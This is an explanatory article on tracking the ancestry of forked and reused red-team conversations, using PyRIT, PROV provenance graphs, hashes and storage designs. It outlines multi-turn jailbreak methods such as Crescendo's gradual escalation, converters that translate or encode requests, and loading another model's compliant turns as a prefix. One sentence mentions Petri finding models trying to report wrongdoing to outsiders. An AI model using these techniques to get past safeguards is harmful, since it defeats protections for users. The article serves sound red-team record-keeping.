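# Lineage and attribution of forked, reused and combined red-team conversations

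## What happens when red teams fork, reuse and combine conversations

Red teaming an AI system means testing it by trying to make it fail. A red team might try to get a chatbot to explain something it shouldn't, or an email assistant to leak private messages. The model or product under test is the target. The person who runs an attack is the operator, and an operation is an exercise with its own purpose, targets and staff. Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). That volume made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that runs attacks automatically and stores the conversations and results in a database.

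A turn is one message to the target and its reply. Some attacks need only one turn, but a multi-turn attack takes several and usually adapts as it goes. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes the usual automated form, in which a second model controlled by the red team writes each new message in response to the target's last reply. A judge checks whether the attack has reached its objective, and the loop repeats until it has or the turns run out. A technique is any reusable way of trying to make a target fail. One well-known multi-turn technique, Crescendo, opens with harmless questions and asks for slightly more each time. If the target refuses, the attacker backtracks and tries another angle. Multi-turn attacks tend to draw out harmful replies more reliably than single messages do, but they need more requests.

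A message from the attacker may pass through a converter, a program that transforms it before it reaches the target. The converter might translate the message, put it into the past tense or encode it as a string of letters and digits. The target can therefore receive text that is completely different from what the operator wrote. In the sample run in Microsoft's *Resending Prompts Using Memory Labels Example*, PyRIT prints both versions, one above the other.

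The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, can be a person, a simple program or another model. Model judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team used human experts. A "success" in a log is therefore one judge's decision, and another judge might have decided differently.

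### Why a conversation can be copied and changed

Most chat models don't remember a conversation from one request to the next. With every request, the software around the model sends the whole earlier conversation again, and the model produces the next reply from that text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the API "stateless" for this reason, and adds that developers can write the earlier replies themselves instead of using ones from Claude, the company's model.

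OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives an example request with three lines of a knock-knock joke: "knock knock", "Who's there?" and "Orange". The request labels the middle line as the model's own, though a programmer typed it. The model continues from there.

For practical purposes, a conversation is a list of labelled messages. Anyone who has the list can resend the first four messages, delete or reword one, or send the whole list to a different model. The messages before a given point are the prefix. A transcript is a stored conversation together with the data recorded about it.

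There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's option to store conversations on its servers. A developer can continue from a stored reply by giving its identifier, or start two separate continuations from the same reply. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, which deletes the stored thread no more than an hour after its last use. Some products don't allow the history to be changed at all. PyRIT's connector to Microsoft's Copilot supports long conversations but, as Microsoft notes, cannot alter earlier messages, so attacks that depend on rewriting history do not run against it. A copy can also look complete when it isn't. For reasoning models, OpenAI tells developers who manage the history themselves to send back every item of earlier output, including encrypted reasoning, which someone who copies only the visible text will miss.

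### Forking, reusing and mixing

A fork is a new conversation that copies another up to a chosen message and then continues separately. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a paper about ActiveGraph, a system for running AI agents, defines a fork the same way in terms of logs. The fork inherits the parent's events up to a cutoff and then keeps its own log, and the parent doesn't change. One reason to fork a run is to save the cost of repeating model calls. If someone forks a 200-step run to change a setting at step 150, ActiveGraph serves the first 149 steps from storage and makes no new model calls for them.

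Red teamers also fork a conversation to try several next messages from a promising point, which may have taken a long time to reach. CoPyRIT, the graphical interface to PyRIT, puts a branch button beside each of the target's replies. According to Microsoft, an operator who opens a colleague's old attack can read it but not add to it. A button marked "Continue with your target" makes a copy that the operator can continue.

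Automated attackers also fork conversations. Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and later handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Its auditor model converses with the target and can roll the conversation back to an earlier point. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the rollback resets the target's side completely, while the auditor's history still includes everything from the abandoned branch. The auditor's next message may therefore be influenced by replies that are not in the target's current history.

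Reusing a transcript means placing messages from an earlier conversation at the start of a new test, often in another operation and against another model. The messages are copied as in a fork, but the target may receive another model's replies as if they were its own. Microsoft's *Precomputing Turns for Attacks* recommends reuse to save time, because gradual attacks are slow and a team testing a new model may already have good openings from an old one. In its example, the first turns come from a version of GPT-4o labelled "unsafe". The script loads them at the start of a conversation with a DeepSeek model and continues the attack, using converters to put the new messages into the past tense and into Spanish.

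The same method is also used outside red teaming. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with users, removing the older model's last reply and having an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, and its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. This is decent evidence that conversations with one model can help predict how a new one will behave, but it is weaker evidence for red teaming. OpenAI started from a broad sample of ordinary use, whereas a red team picks a prefix because it worked on somebody else's model, and the conversation might never have got that far with the new target.

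A conversation mixes manual and automated messages when a person takes over from an automated attacker, hands the conversation to one, or edits what it drafted. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT moved their team from fully manual probing to work supported by automation, but they argue against removing people from the process, because setting priorities and designing attacks on whole systems need human judgement. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) presents an interface for this collaboration, in which red teamers invent personas and the program uses them to vary its prompts. Eleven industry practitioners took part in its user study. A message from such a session can have two authors, and its text alone will not show how much each contributed.

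### Lineage, cause and credit

Once conversations have ancestors, people looking at a failure tend to run three different questions together.

A conversation's lineage is the record of which earlier messages, edits and runs it derives from. Where the text came from is a matter of historical fact, and a good record can show it.

Causal attribution means finding how much each technique or message contributed to the target's failure. A record of ancestry cannot settle this. Someone has to change one thing, keep the rest the same and see whether the outcome changes. Anthropic ran such tests with Petri after noticing that some models, placed in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. It found that the freedom given to the model, the complicity of the company's leaders and the seriousness of the wrongdoing each had a consistent effect.

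Credit depends partly on lineage, partly on cause, and partly on what a team chooses to value. An operator who spent a day building a prefix may have a fair claim to credit even if a later test shows that the final message would have worked without it.

A conversation's lineage doesn't establish which message caused a failure, though it is natural to suspect the one just before it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied conversations in which a model had received a task piece by piece and had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies, one at a time, with the word "Acknowledged", sent the user's later messages again unchanged and scored the new final answer. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements made no difference. Re-running a model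 can change its answer even without an edit, so they also compared edited with unedited re-runs for one of the five models. The edits improved results beyond what re-running alone did.

These were ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics, and the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, so the percentage does not carry over to attacks. In attacks too, though, a dull reply in the middle of a transcript can plausibly affect how the conversation ends.

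Little is known about why attacks work. *MT-JailBench* (2026) observes that it is often unclear what makes multi-turn attacks succeed, because researchers have seldom compared them under the same conditions. It sets out to compare five of them while fixing factors such as the number of turns and retries. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly say that, in practice, a team that has found a harmful reply usually has little insight into why the prompt produced it.

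### Ana, Ben and Carla

In an invented example, Ana runs an automated attacker against a model, M1, for six turns (conversation A), and M1 refuses at turn 6. Her colleague Ben reads the transcript, thinks the attack went wrong near the end, and forks A after turn 4 to create conversation B. He writes turn 5 of B by hand, and M1 partly complies.

Later, in a second operation, Carla tests a different model, M2. In conversation C, she loads B's five turns as history and sends a sixth message through a translation converter, and M2 complies. To see whether the result was a fluke, she re-sends that sixth message from the same history 20 times, and M2 complies 14 times.

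The transcript of C reads as one continuous chat, but its parts have different origins:

| Turns in C | Author of the message | Source of the reply | Conversation where the exchange took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Ana's automated attacker | M1 | A |
| 5 | Ben, by hand | M1, partly complying | B |
| 6 | Carla, through a translation converter | M2, complying | C |

Suppose the log records C only as "translation attack on M2, success". An engineer at the company that makes M2 tries to reproduce the finding by sending the translated message by itself in a new conversation. M2 may well refuse. If it does, the engineer closes the finding as impossible to reproduce, although the attempt failed only because it left out the five earlier turns.

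Or the engineer trusts the line and trains M2 to be more careful with translated requests. That might be the right fix, but it might not help at all if the attack succeeded mainly because of M1's half-compliant reply at turn 5 and Carla's message would have worked in English too. All 20 of Carla's repetitions used both the history and the translation, so they can't show which explanation is right. Someone would have to test the two separately, but nobody reading that line would know there was a history to test.

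The line also doesn't show that M2 wrote only one of the six replies. It is unknown whether M2 would ever have given the partial answer at turn 5, and this matters a good deal when judging how exposed M2 is to a user who starts a new conversation.

The line also omits how often M2 complied. M2 did so in 14 of 20 repetitions, or 70%, but the line would read the same if it had complied only once. Copied turns, by contrast, inflate counts. The three transcripts contain 6, 5 and 6 turns, 17 in total, but nine of those are copies, so only eight exchanges with a model took place, not counting Carla's repetitions.

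Ana and Ben no longer appear in the line either. Read by itself, Ana's conversation is an attack that ended in a refusal. A manager reviewing the first operation might see no reason to keep it, even though the successful conversation begins with four of its turns.

Real logs usually contain more than one line. Microsoft describes the history view in CoPyRIT as having columns for the outcome, attack type, target, operator, operation, converters, and the number of messages and conversations. Operators cannot remove the operator and operation labels. For C, the view would show Carla, the second operation, M2, the translation converter and a success. B is harder to enter because the outcome can only be success, failure or undetermined, and M1 partly complied. No column records the conversation an attack came from. Carla could add that as her own label if she thought to do so.

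## Designing a record that can hold a conversation's ancestry

A label that Carla types by hand helps only people who know to look for it, and another operator might word the same fact differently. A team that wants to search for ancestry has to build ancestry into how it stores conversations.

### From a list to a graph

The simplest store is a flat list with one entry per transcript, so A, B and C would be three entries with nothing connecting them. Someone who suspects a connection can compare the texts and notice that all three open with the same four turns. They still can't tell who copied whom, or whether anybody copied at all, since two operators who start from the same published script will also have matching openings. If Carla had corrected a typo in turn 2 before loading the history, the matching opening of B and C would end after turn 1, although turns 3 to 5 would still be identical.

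A tree solves this for forks. Each item in a tree has at most one parent but can have many children, and one parent is enough because a fork copies one conversation. Each conversation stores the identifier of the conversation it came from and the last turn copied, so B stores "A, turn 4" and C stores "B, turn 5". Following these links back from C leads to B and then A, and following them forward from A finds everything built on it.

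A tree isn't enough once someone combines material from two conversations. Suppose Carla had also taken an exchange from an unrelated conversation, D, and inserted it between turns 5 and 6 of C. C would then have two parents, but a tree allows only one parent per item. The record should instead be a directed acyclic graph, a set of items joined by arrows in which an item can have several parents but no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Loops can't occur in an accurate record, because people can only copy what already exists.

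*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes ContextBranch, a tool that lets programmers save, fork and switch between conversations with a model. Its branches form a tree, but its "inject" operation copies chosen messages from one branch into another. In the paper's worked example, a programmer spends 12 turns on a slow data pipeline, then explores the programming language Rust on one branch and Dask, a Python tool, on another. The programmer later injects one of the Rust replies into the Dask branch. ContextBranch saves the source of the injected message as metadata, but a search that follows only parent links will miss that source.

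In the example, ContextBranch places the injected Rust reply right after the 12 shared turns, before the Dask messages. The model wrote its Dask replies before the injection, without the Rust reply in its input, but the transcript reads as if the Rust reply had been there. Message order is therefore poor evidence of what a model received, so a record has to keep the input to each call separately.

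### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such graphs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

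An entity has "fixed aspects", so when one of those aspects changes, the result is a new entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after the drive to Cambridge are two entities. A conversation changes as it grows, so B after turn 4 and B after turn 5 are also two entities. Ben's message in B and Carla's copy of it in C are separate entities too, even though the words are identical. If they shared one node, the record couldn't show that one came from the other.

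PROV's relations run from the later thing to the earlier one. Applied to the three conversations, they come out as follows:

| Relation | Conversation A | Conversation B | Conversation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| used: an activity drew on an entity | Each call to M1 used all the messages up to that point | The call at turn 5 used the four copied turns and Ben's message | The call at turn 6 used the five copied turns and the translated message |
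| wasGeneratedBy: an activity produced an entity | Six calls to M1 generated six replies | One call to M1 generated the partial answer | One call to M2 generated the final answer |
| wasDerivedFrom: an entity came out of an earlier one | None | Turns 1 to 4, from A | Turns 1 to 5, from B; the translated message, from Carla's English original |
| wasRevisionOf: an entity is a revised version of an earlier one | None | B as a whole, of A | None |
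| wasAttributedTo: an agent bears responsibility for an entity | Messages to Ana's attacker, replies to M1 | New message to Ben, new reply to M1 | New message to Carla, new reply to M2 |

In W3C's notation, the last exchange of C looks like this:

```
used(call_C6, C_turns_1_to_5)
used(call_C6, C6_translated)
wasDerivedFrom(C6_translated, C6_original, [prov:type="translation"])
wasGeneratedBy(C6_reply, call_C6)
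wasAttributedTo(C6_reply, M2)
```

The wasRevisionOf row involves some judgement. W3C treats a revision as a derivation that keeps substantial content from the original. B fits, because Ben kept four of A's six turns and replaced the ending. Carla kept all of B, but she was testing another model, not trying to improve B, so plain derivation seems to fit better. W3C writes a revision as a derivation with a type attached, while the Python library prov has a separate wasRevisionOf function. Both also have a quotation relation for copying some or all of an earlier item, which describes the copied turns exactly.

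The difference between "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" is easy to miss. Ben read all of A before he wrote his message, so his writing used A's last two turns, which don't appear in B. His message may or may not derive from them. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. A derivation requires some influence, and W3C leaves open how to establish that. In C, a log can show that the call to M2 used turn 3, but not that turn 3 affected the reply.

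Copied text also complicates attribution. In W3C's example of a quotation, Luc copies a paragraph from Paul's blog. W3C attributes the copy to Luc and the original blog to Paul. By that rule, the copy of Ben's message in C belongs to Carla. That is reasonable, since she put it there, but a program that reads only C's attributions, without first following the quotation links back, will name Carla as the author of Ben's work. Ana's attacker is software, so the record needs one more relation, actedOnBehalfOf, to link it to Ana. W3C does not specify how much responsibility each of them bears.

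### Extending PROV to AI agents

PROV has no built-in type for a prompt or a call to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds both. Its AIModelInvocation activity uses a prompt and a model, and the model's entry includes the name, provider and settings. The invocation generates a response, which the graph attributes to an AI agent.

The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. An AI agent chooses the control settings for each printed layer, and each decision feeds into the next, so one bad decision can damage later layers. A user who finds a faulty decision can trace it back to the prompt and data behind it, and forward to the results it affected. The evaluation is preliminary and consists of example queries on a workflow that imitates the real one.

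The forward search would be useful to a red team. If Ben discovers that M1 was misconfigured on the day of his test, he can start from B and find C and anything else that reused his turns. But the attribution rule needs a change, because PROV-AGENT attributes a response to the AI agent whose tool called the model. In an automated attack, the attacking program calls the target, so an unmodified graph could attribute the target's harmful answer to the attacking program. Treating M1 and M2 as software agents, as in the table, avoids this.

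Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and proposed a further extension with nine relations. They deliberately left out time order, because the order of two steps doesn't show that the later one depended on the earlier one. They also label each link by its origin. The running software emits "instrumented" links, and people or models add "inferred" links afterwards. "Declared" links, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest, are an agent's own reports.

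The same labels suit red-team records. A link that the tool saves when Ben forks A is instrumented, a link that someone guesses from matching text is inferred, and Carla's hand-typed label is close to a declared link. If the database stores all three as the same kind of link, a guessed link will look as reliable as a logged one.

### Three storage designs

A database can store the same graph in several ways. One is to copy the rows. When A is forked, the database writes four new turns under B's identifier, each with a pointer to its original. This design suits PyRIT's basic layout, since Microsoft defines a conversation as a list of messages that share one conversation identifier. A single query retrieves B, and deleting A leaves B intact.

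Storing each conversation in full duplicates the shared turns. A, B and C take up 17 turns of storage for eight exchanges. Carla's 20 repetitions, stored as separate conversations, would add another 120 turns, of which 100 are copies. If an attacker forks after every turn, producing n conversations of lengths 1 to n, the database holds n(n + 1)/2 turns instead of n. For 100 conversations, that is 5,050 turns instead of 100. Text is cheap to store, so the greater danger is probably that someone will count the copies as new tests.

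The information that copied rows lose depends on where their pointers lead. If C's copy of turn 3 points to A, where the text first appeared, the record skips B, and nobody can tell that Carla got the turn through Ben's fork. A pointer to the immediate source, in B, is safer because a program can continue from there to A.

Facts stored once per conversation can also become misleading. According to Microsoft, a PyRIT conversation always has a single target, which PyRIT records once for the whole conversation. The recorded target for C is M2, although M1 wrote five of the six replies. M1's partial answer at turn 5 looks like M2's unless the reader follows the pointers.

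Parent pointers remove the repetition. The database stores each message once, with the identifier of the message before it, and a conversation is a pointer to its last message. To display C, a program starts from M2's final reply and follows the parent pointers back through 11 earlier messages. Ben's fork needs no copying because the parent of his new message is M1's reply at turn 4. The database stores eight turns in total for the three conversations.

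The tradeoff is that conversations depend on one another. Deleting turn 2 breaks all three conversations, and rewording it in place changes their histories. A safe edit has to create a new message and new versions of every later message the operator wants to keep. Some history is also lost. A's fifth turn and B's fifth turn have the same parent, and the links don't show that B's is the fork. If Ben had forked A without sending a message, the record would not show the fork at all. Since each message has only one parent, the exchange inserted from D would need an extra pointer to its source.

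An append-only event log records what people and programs did, and nobody changes old entries. There is an entry when Ana's attacker sends a message, when M1 replies, when Ben forks A after turn 4 and when Carla turns on the converter. The software reconstructs the conversations by reading the log from the beginning, as *The Log is the Agent* describes for ActiveGraph. *L3M* (2026), about another system for running agents, points out that this design makes replaying, rewinding and forking the same computation, run over different opening stretches of the log.

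An event log can keep things the other designs tend to lose, such as abandoned branches, retries and Ben's unused fork. It also adds little delay. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building programming agents, reports that saving an event took less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash took less than 20 milliseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the wait for a model's reply.

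One drawback of a log is that people need software to turn it into a readable conversation, and that software must still be able to read entries written years earlier. A rule against changing old entries also makes it awkward to delete someone's personal data. Logs can become large, too. *inspect_ai.event* documents the log of Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Each model call's entry contains the full list of input messages, so the first message of a six-turn conversation appears six times.

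That repetition would be useful in the ContextBranch example, though, because the entries would show that the Rust reply was missing from the input when the model wrote about Dask. Inspect's entries also record whether a call read its reply from a cache. If Carla's 20 repetitions had all read the same cached reply, she would have had one result, not 20. Inspect groups events into spans that can be rebuilt into a tree. Each span has at most one parent, so a conversation combined from several others would still need separate links to its sources.

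Replaying a conversation in full takes more than a log of the operator's actions. *SenWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that can repeat its own random choices from a fixed starting number, called a seed. The seed doesn't control an outside model's version, sampling or retries, so the record also needs the model's responses and settings.

Teams can shorten a log by leaving out events that can be inferred from others. *ESAA* (2026), which applies event logs to software-writing agents, reports a case study that used five event types instead of the full design's 15, because the internal steps could be worked out from the rest. This is sensible for bookkeeping events, but leaving out forks would be a mistake, because nobody could tell from later messages that Ben had read A to the end and chosen to go back to turn 4.

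A small team whose tool already copies rows can get most of the benefit with little work by storing a pointer from each copy to its immediate source. An event log makes more sense for a team whose automated attackers roll back conversations hundreds of times a day. The team can still generate ordinary tables from the log for people to read.

### What a hash can establish

Unlike a pointer, which only leads to a message, a hash can reveal whether someone has changed the message since the hash was recorded. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as the 64 characters produced by the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Two different texts could share a hash, but the chance of this by accident is negligible.

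Identical texts can have different histories, so a hash of the text does not record its lineage. For example, M1's refusal at the end of A might match a refusal by M2 in another operation word for word. The two hashes would be equal even though neither reply came from the other.

ContextBranch can erase ancestry because it identifies each saved conversation by the SHA-256 hash of its contents. When a user saves a conversation, the program checks whether that hash already exists and, if it does, returns the existing entry without storing a new parent link. If two people reach the same messages by different routes, the second person gets the first person's entry, with the first person's parent. This avoids redundant storage, as Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari point out, but a red team would lose the record of the second route.

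Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, saves each version as a commit. A commit contains a hash of the project's files, the hashes of its parent commits, the author, the date and a message. Git hashes all of this to produce the commit's identifier, so two commits with identical files but different parents have different identifiers. A merge commit joins lines of work and has two or more parents, so Git's history is a directed acyclic graph.

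A red team can do the same with messages. Let H be the hash function, m a message, and p₁ to pₖ the messages that m directly follows or copies. Each message then gets two hashes:

- text hash: T(m) = H(text of m)
- lineage hash: L(m) = H(T(m), role of m, author of m, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

The text hash finds every copy of a message in the database. The lineage hash makes changes to a message's history detectable. If somebody alters a word in turn 1 of A, the recomputed lineage hash changes for that message and every message descended from it, down to M2's reply in C. The lineage hash should include only facts that will stay fixed. If it included the judge's verdict, correcting a verdict would make the message look as if its ancestry had changed.

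A red team should hash text exactly as it was sent. Some accented letters have two encodings that look the same on screen, but a model may process them differently, and an attack might depend on the difference. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching signed histories to media files. For plain text, C2PA (2026) converts both encodings to a single form before hashing, which works for articles but would hide the difference in a red-team record.

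Hashes don't correct mistakes. If Carla enters A as her source when she used B, the lineage hash will preserve the error. Someone who can rewrite the whole database can also change a message and recompute every later hash undetected, unless someone has signed the latest hash or kept a copy of it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared.

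### Continuing a conversation and borrowing from one

PROV's wasDerivedFrom covers both Ben's fork and Carla's reuse of B, although they did different things. C2PA has more specific terms for media files. *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) calls earlier material an ingredient, which can have one of three relations to the new item. If someone retouches a photograph, the original is parentOf the new version. If they paste in a background, the background is componentOf it. The prompt for the model that made the background has the relation inputTo. C2PA describes this relation as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation", meaning that the prompt affected the picture but isn't part of it.

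By analogy, A is parentOf B, because Ben opened A and continued it with the same model. B is componentOf C, because Carla started a new conversation with another model and placed B's turns in it. The exchange from D would be a second component. In Petri, the auditor's history includes replies from abandoned branches, which are inputTo its next message. Ben's reading of A's failed ending is similar, although C2PA defines inputTo for computational processes, not people.

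An item can have at most one parentOf ingredient, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing ingredients*, a guide for developers who use the standard. The parentOf links therefore form a tree, which is easy to draw, and the other two relations record the remaining links in the graph. Storing the relation with each link makes it possible to search for conversations that continue A, which finds only B, or for conversations that contain any of A's text, which finds both B and C.

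### The minimum record and its checks

A usable record needs fields at three levels. In the table below, a run is one execution of an attack or test, by a person or a program. C6-message is the message Carla sent at turn 6, and C6-reply is M2's answer.

| Record | Field | Entry for conversation C |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Identifier and position | C5-reply is tenth, C6-message eleventh, C6-reply twelfth |
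| Message | Previous message | For C6-message, C5-reply |
| Message | Text as written and as sent | For C6-message, Carla's English and the translation |
| Message | Role and actual author | C5-reply: target, M1. C6-message: operator, Carla. C6-reply: target, M2 |
| Message | Immediate source, if copied | For C5-reply, B5-reply. For C6-message and C6-reply, none |
| Message | Text hash and lineage hash | Both, for all twelve messages |
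| Conversation | Identifier, operation and target | C, second operation, M2 |
| Conversation | Sources, relation and last turn taken | B, componentOf, turn 5 |
| Conversation | How the link came to exist | The tool saved it when Carla loaded the history |
| Run | Identifier, operator and time | C-run-1, Carla, time of sending |
| Run | Model version and settings | M2's exact version, standing instructions and sampling settings |
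| Run | Converter and settings | Translation, with the language and the translating program |
| Run | Full input to the call | The ten messages of turns 1 to 5, then the translated message |
| Run | Reply, and whether new or cached | C6-reply, new |
| Run | Judge and verdict | The judge's name and version; success |

Carla's 20 repetitions add 20 run records, each with its own reply and verdict. They can all refer to the same input.

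The source field needs separate values for "none" and "unknown". If both cases are left blank, a conversation that started from nothing looks the same as one whose source nobody wrote down. When an ingredient has no history of its own, C2PA's checking procedure normally reports its unknown provenance as information rather than as a failure. Old transcripts with no recorded source should be treated the same way.

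A program can then look for broken records. To find cycles, it removes every item with no sources, then repeatedly removes any item whose sources have all been removed. If B came from A and C came from B, it removes A, B and C in that order. If somebody has also entered C as the source of A, it can't remove any of the three. Every item left at the end is part of a cycle or descends from one. Cycles probably come from links typed by hand or from merging databases that used the same identifiers for different conversations.

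C2PA provides a good model for handling missing parents and mismatched hashes. Its validator traces and lists all of an item's ancestors, then checks each one. It has one failure code for an ancestor's record that it cannot find and another for a record whose hash differs from the stored value. In C, a program would look up B5-reply as the source of C5-reply. If B5-reply is gone, C has a missing parent. If it is there, the program recomputes the text hash and compares it with the hash stored for C5-reply. A mismatch means that someone changed one of the texts, or that two programs encoded the same text differently. The team needs a backup to compare against to determine which happened.

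Dates provide another check. In PROV, nothing can use an entity before it exists, so a copy dated earlier than its source suggests a reversed link or a wrong clock. PROV-CONSTRAINTS, a companion W3C document, sets out the formal rules for valid records.

A broken link shouldn't invalidate the whole conversation. The Content Authenticity Initiative notes that an item's record can be valid while an ingredient's is not, or the reverse. If B's record turns out to be damaged, the log of Carla's message and M2's reply at turn 6 is still good evidence that M2 complied after receiving that input. Only the origin of the first five turns is in doubt, so the program should flag that link and leave the rest of C alone.

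## Recording a fork

PyRIT uses the first storage design, copying rows, so Ben's fork of A gets its own copy of the first four turns. Each copied message keeps one field, original_prompt_id, that links it to the original message in A.

PyRIT worked this way in mid-2026. According to *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, version 1.0.0 followed on July 24 with a reorganised architecture, and version 1.1.0 on September 4. The fields may behave differently in newer versions, so teams using them may want to check.

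### What PyRIT writes

Microsoft documents three functions for copying. `duplicate_conversation` copies a whole conversation. `duplicate_conversation_excluding_last_turn` drops the final turn, which suits an attacker that wants to take back a message after a refusal. `duplicate_messages` copies whatever messages a program passes to it. Ben drops two turns, so his fork needs `duplicate_messages`. The function creates an identifier for conversation B and gives every copied message a new identifier and a new timestamp. M1's reply at turn 3 then appears twice in the database, with these values (real identifiers are long random strings):

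| Field | Original in A | Copy in B |
|---|---|---|
| conversation_id | A | B |
| id | 306 | 941 |
| timestamp | Monday, 10:14 | Tuesday, 15:30 |
| original_prompt_id | 306 | 306 |
| Text and position | M1's reply, turn 3 | The same |

Ben's message at turn 5 is new, so its id and its original_prompt_id are equal. A program can find the copied messages in any conversation by selecting the rows where the two differ.

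B needs its own conversation identifier because, as Microsoft warns, continuing two branches under one identifier would corrupt the memory. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_interface*, from an older release, shows that PyRIT gives each new message the next number after the highest one in its conversation. If Ben's message had A's identifier, PyRIT would wrongly place it after M1's refusal at turn 6, and it would look like Ana's seventh turn.

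In that older release, copies got new identifiers but kept their original timestamps. An upgraded database may therefore contain some copied replies timestamped when M1 answered and others timestamped when somebody made the copy.

With the newer behaviour, a search for everything M1 wrote on Tuesday will return four replies it wrote on Monday. But the new timestamps also show when the fork happened, which can settle whether Ben chose to leave out A's fifth turn. That turn dates from Monday and the copies in B from Tuesday, so the turn already existed when Ben forked A, and he forked from an earlier point. If the copies were older than the fifth turn, he would have copied all of A as it then stood.

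### Why copies share scores

A score in PyRIT is a judge's verdict on a message. M1 wrote its reply at turn 3 only once, and copying that reply into B gives the judge nothing new to assess. So when a judge scores a copy, the older release looks up the original_prompt_id and attaches the score to the original, and both messages share it.

Collecting scores row by row would fetch a shared score once for every copy of a message. PyRIT prevents this by skipping any message whose original_prompt_id it has already processed.

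The difference can be large. Suppose Ben makes ten forks of A after turn 4 and sends one new message in each, and a judge marks every reply as a refusal or not. M1 refuses only once, at the end of A. The database holds 56 replies, six in A and five in each fork, but M1 wrote only 16 of them. The refusal rate is 1 in 16, or about 6%. Without de-duplication it would come out as 1 in 56, under 2%. (The 16 replies still aren't independent of one another, which is a separate statistical problem.)

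Sharing works well when a verdict depends only on the reply and what came before it, but badly when the verdict also depends on later turns. If a judge reads the whole of B and marks turn 3 as the first step of a successful attack, that verdict will also appear in A, where the attack failed. Each score's task field holds the attacker's objective, and reading it helps when two forks pursued different objectives. When they pursued the same one, it is safer to attach a verdict about a whole conversation to its last new reply.

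If a program copies a message and then edits it, the copy's original_prompt_id still leads to the old text and its scores. Comparing hashes would reveal the edit, but PyRIT computes a message's hashes only when a program calls the function for it. An edited copy can easily carry the old text's hash, so the program should recompute the hash after any change.

Rows that share an original_prompt_id don't always come from a fork, either. Microsoft's *pyrit models* lists retries as a use for copying a message, and the copy deliberately keeps its original_prompt_id. If Carla's script sends one message three times this way, M2 receives three requests, but the three rows share an original_prompt_id, so anyone who counts requests by that field will count only one.

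The June 2026 documentation still describes the field as a way to track lineage, but a team's version may not share scores in the same way. The team can check by scoring one copied message and seeing whether the score appears in the original conversation.

### What original_prompt_id leaves out

The field points to the first original, which for B is also the immediate source. When someone forks a fork, the two differ, and the field leaves out the immediate source.

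Automated attackers routinely do this. Suppose Ana's attacker continues after M1 refuses at the end of A. It copies A without the last turn, which creates conversation E, and tries a different sixth message. M1 refuses again. The attacker copies E without the last turn, which creates F, and tries a third version of the sixth message. Ben copies all five turns of B into a new conversation, G, and adds a sixth turn.

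| New conversation | Actual source | Where the copies' original_prompt_id leads | Parent a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, turns 1 to 4 | A, turns 1 to 4 | A, correctly |
| E | A, turns 1 to 5 | A, turns 1 to 5 | A, correctly |
| F | E, turns 1 to 5 | A, turns 1 to 5 | A, wrongly |
| G | B, turns 1 to 5 | A, turns 1 to 4; B, turn 5 | B, correctly |

G can still be linked to B because it contains a turn that first appeared in B. F contains nothing that first appeared in E, so its messages don't show a link to E. In general, if a fork copies only messages that its parent had also copied, those messages can't identify the parent. Every conversation with the same copied opening is then an equally good candidate for the parent.

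The attacker wrote F's sixth message after two refusals and may have learned from both. If F appears to come straight from A, it will seem to have succeeded on the second attempt instead of the third.

No field records the fork point. A program can usually work it out by finding the last copied message, which in B is M1's reply at turn 4. This works only for the most recent fork, and only if nobody has since deleted messages or copied in more.

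The message record in Microsoft's source code from May 2026 has no field for a parent. In its `copy_lineage_from` function, "lineage" means a message's conversation, attack, target and labels, not its parent. The function copies these and leaves the message's `original_prompt_id` unchanged.

PyRIT keeps the abandoned conversations. An attack's result records its main conversation and its related ones, including those PyRIT calls pruned, meaning branched. If the attacker registered A and E there, a reader could find both from F's result. The entries form an unordered set, and each holds only an identifier, a type and a description, so the reader would have to work out the order from the timestamps.

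Tracing a copy back to its original is also easier than finding all the copies of a message. The documented search function can filter messages by conversation, label, date or text hash, but not by original_prompt_id, and a matching hash doesn't prove that one message was copied from another. A team that wants to find all the copies has to write its own database query.

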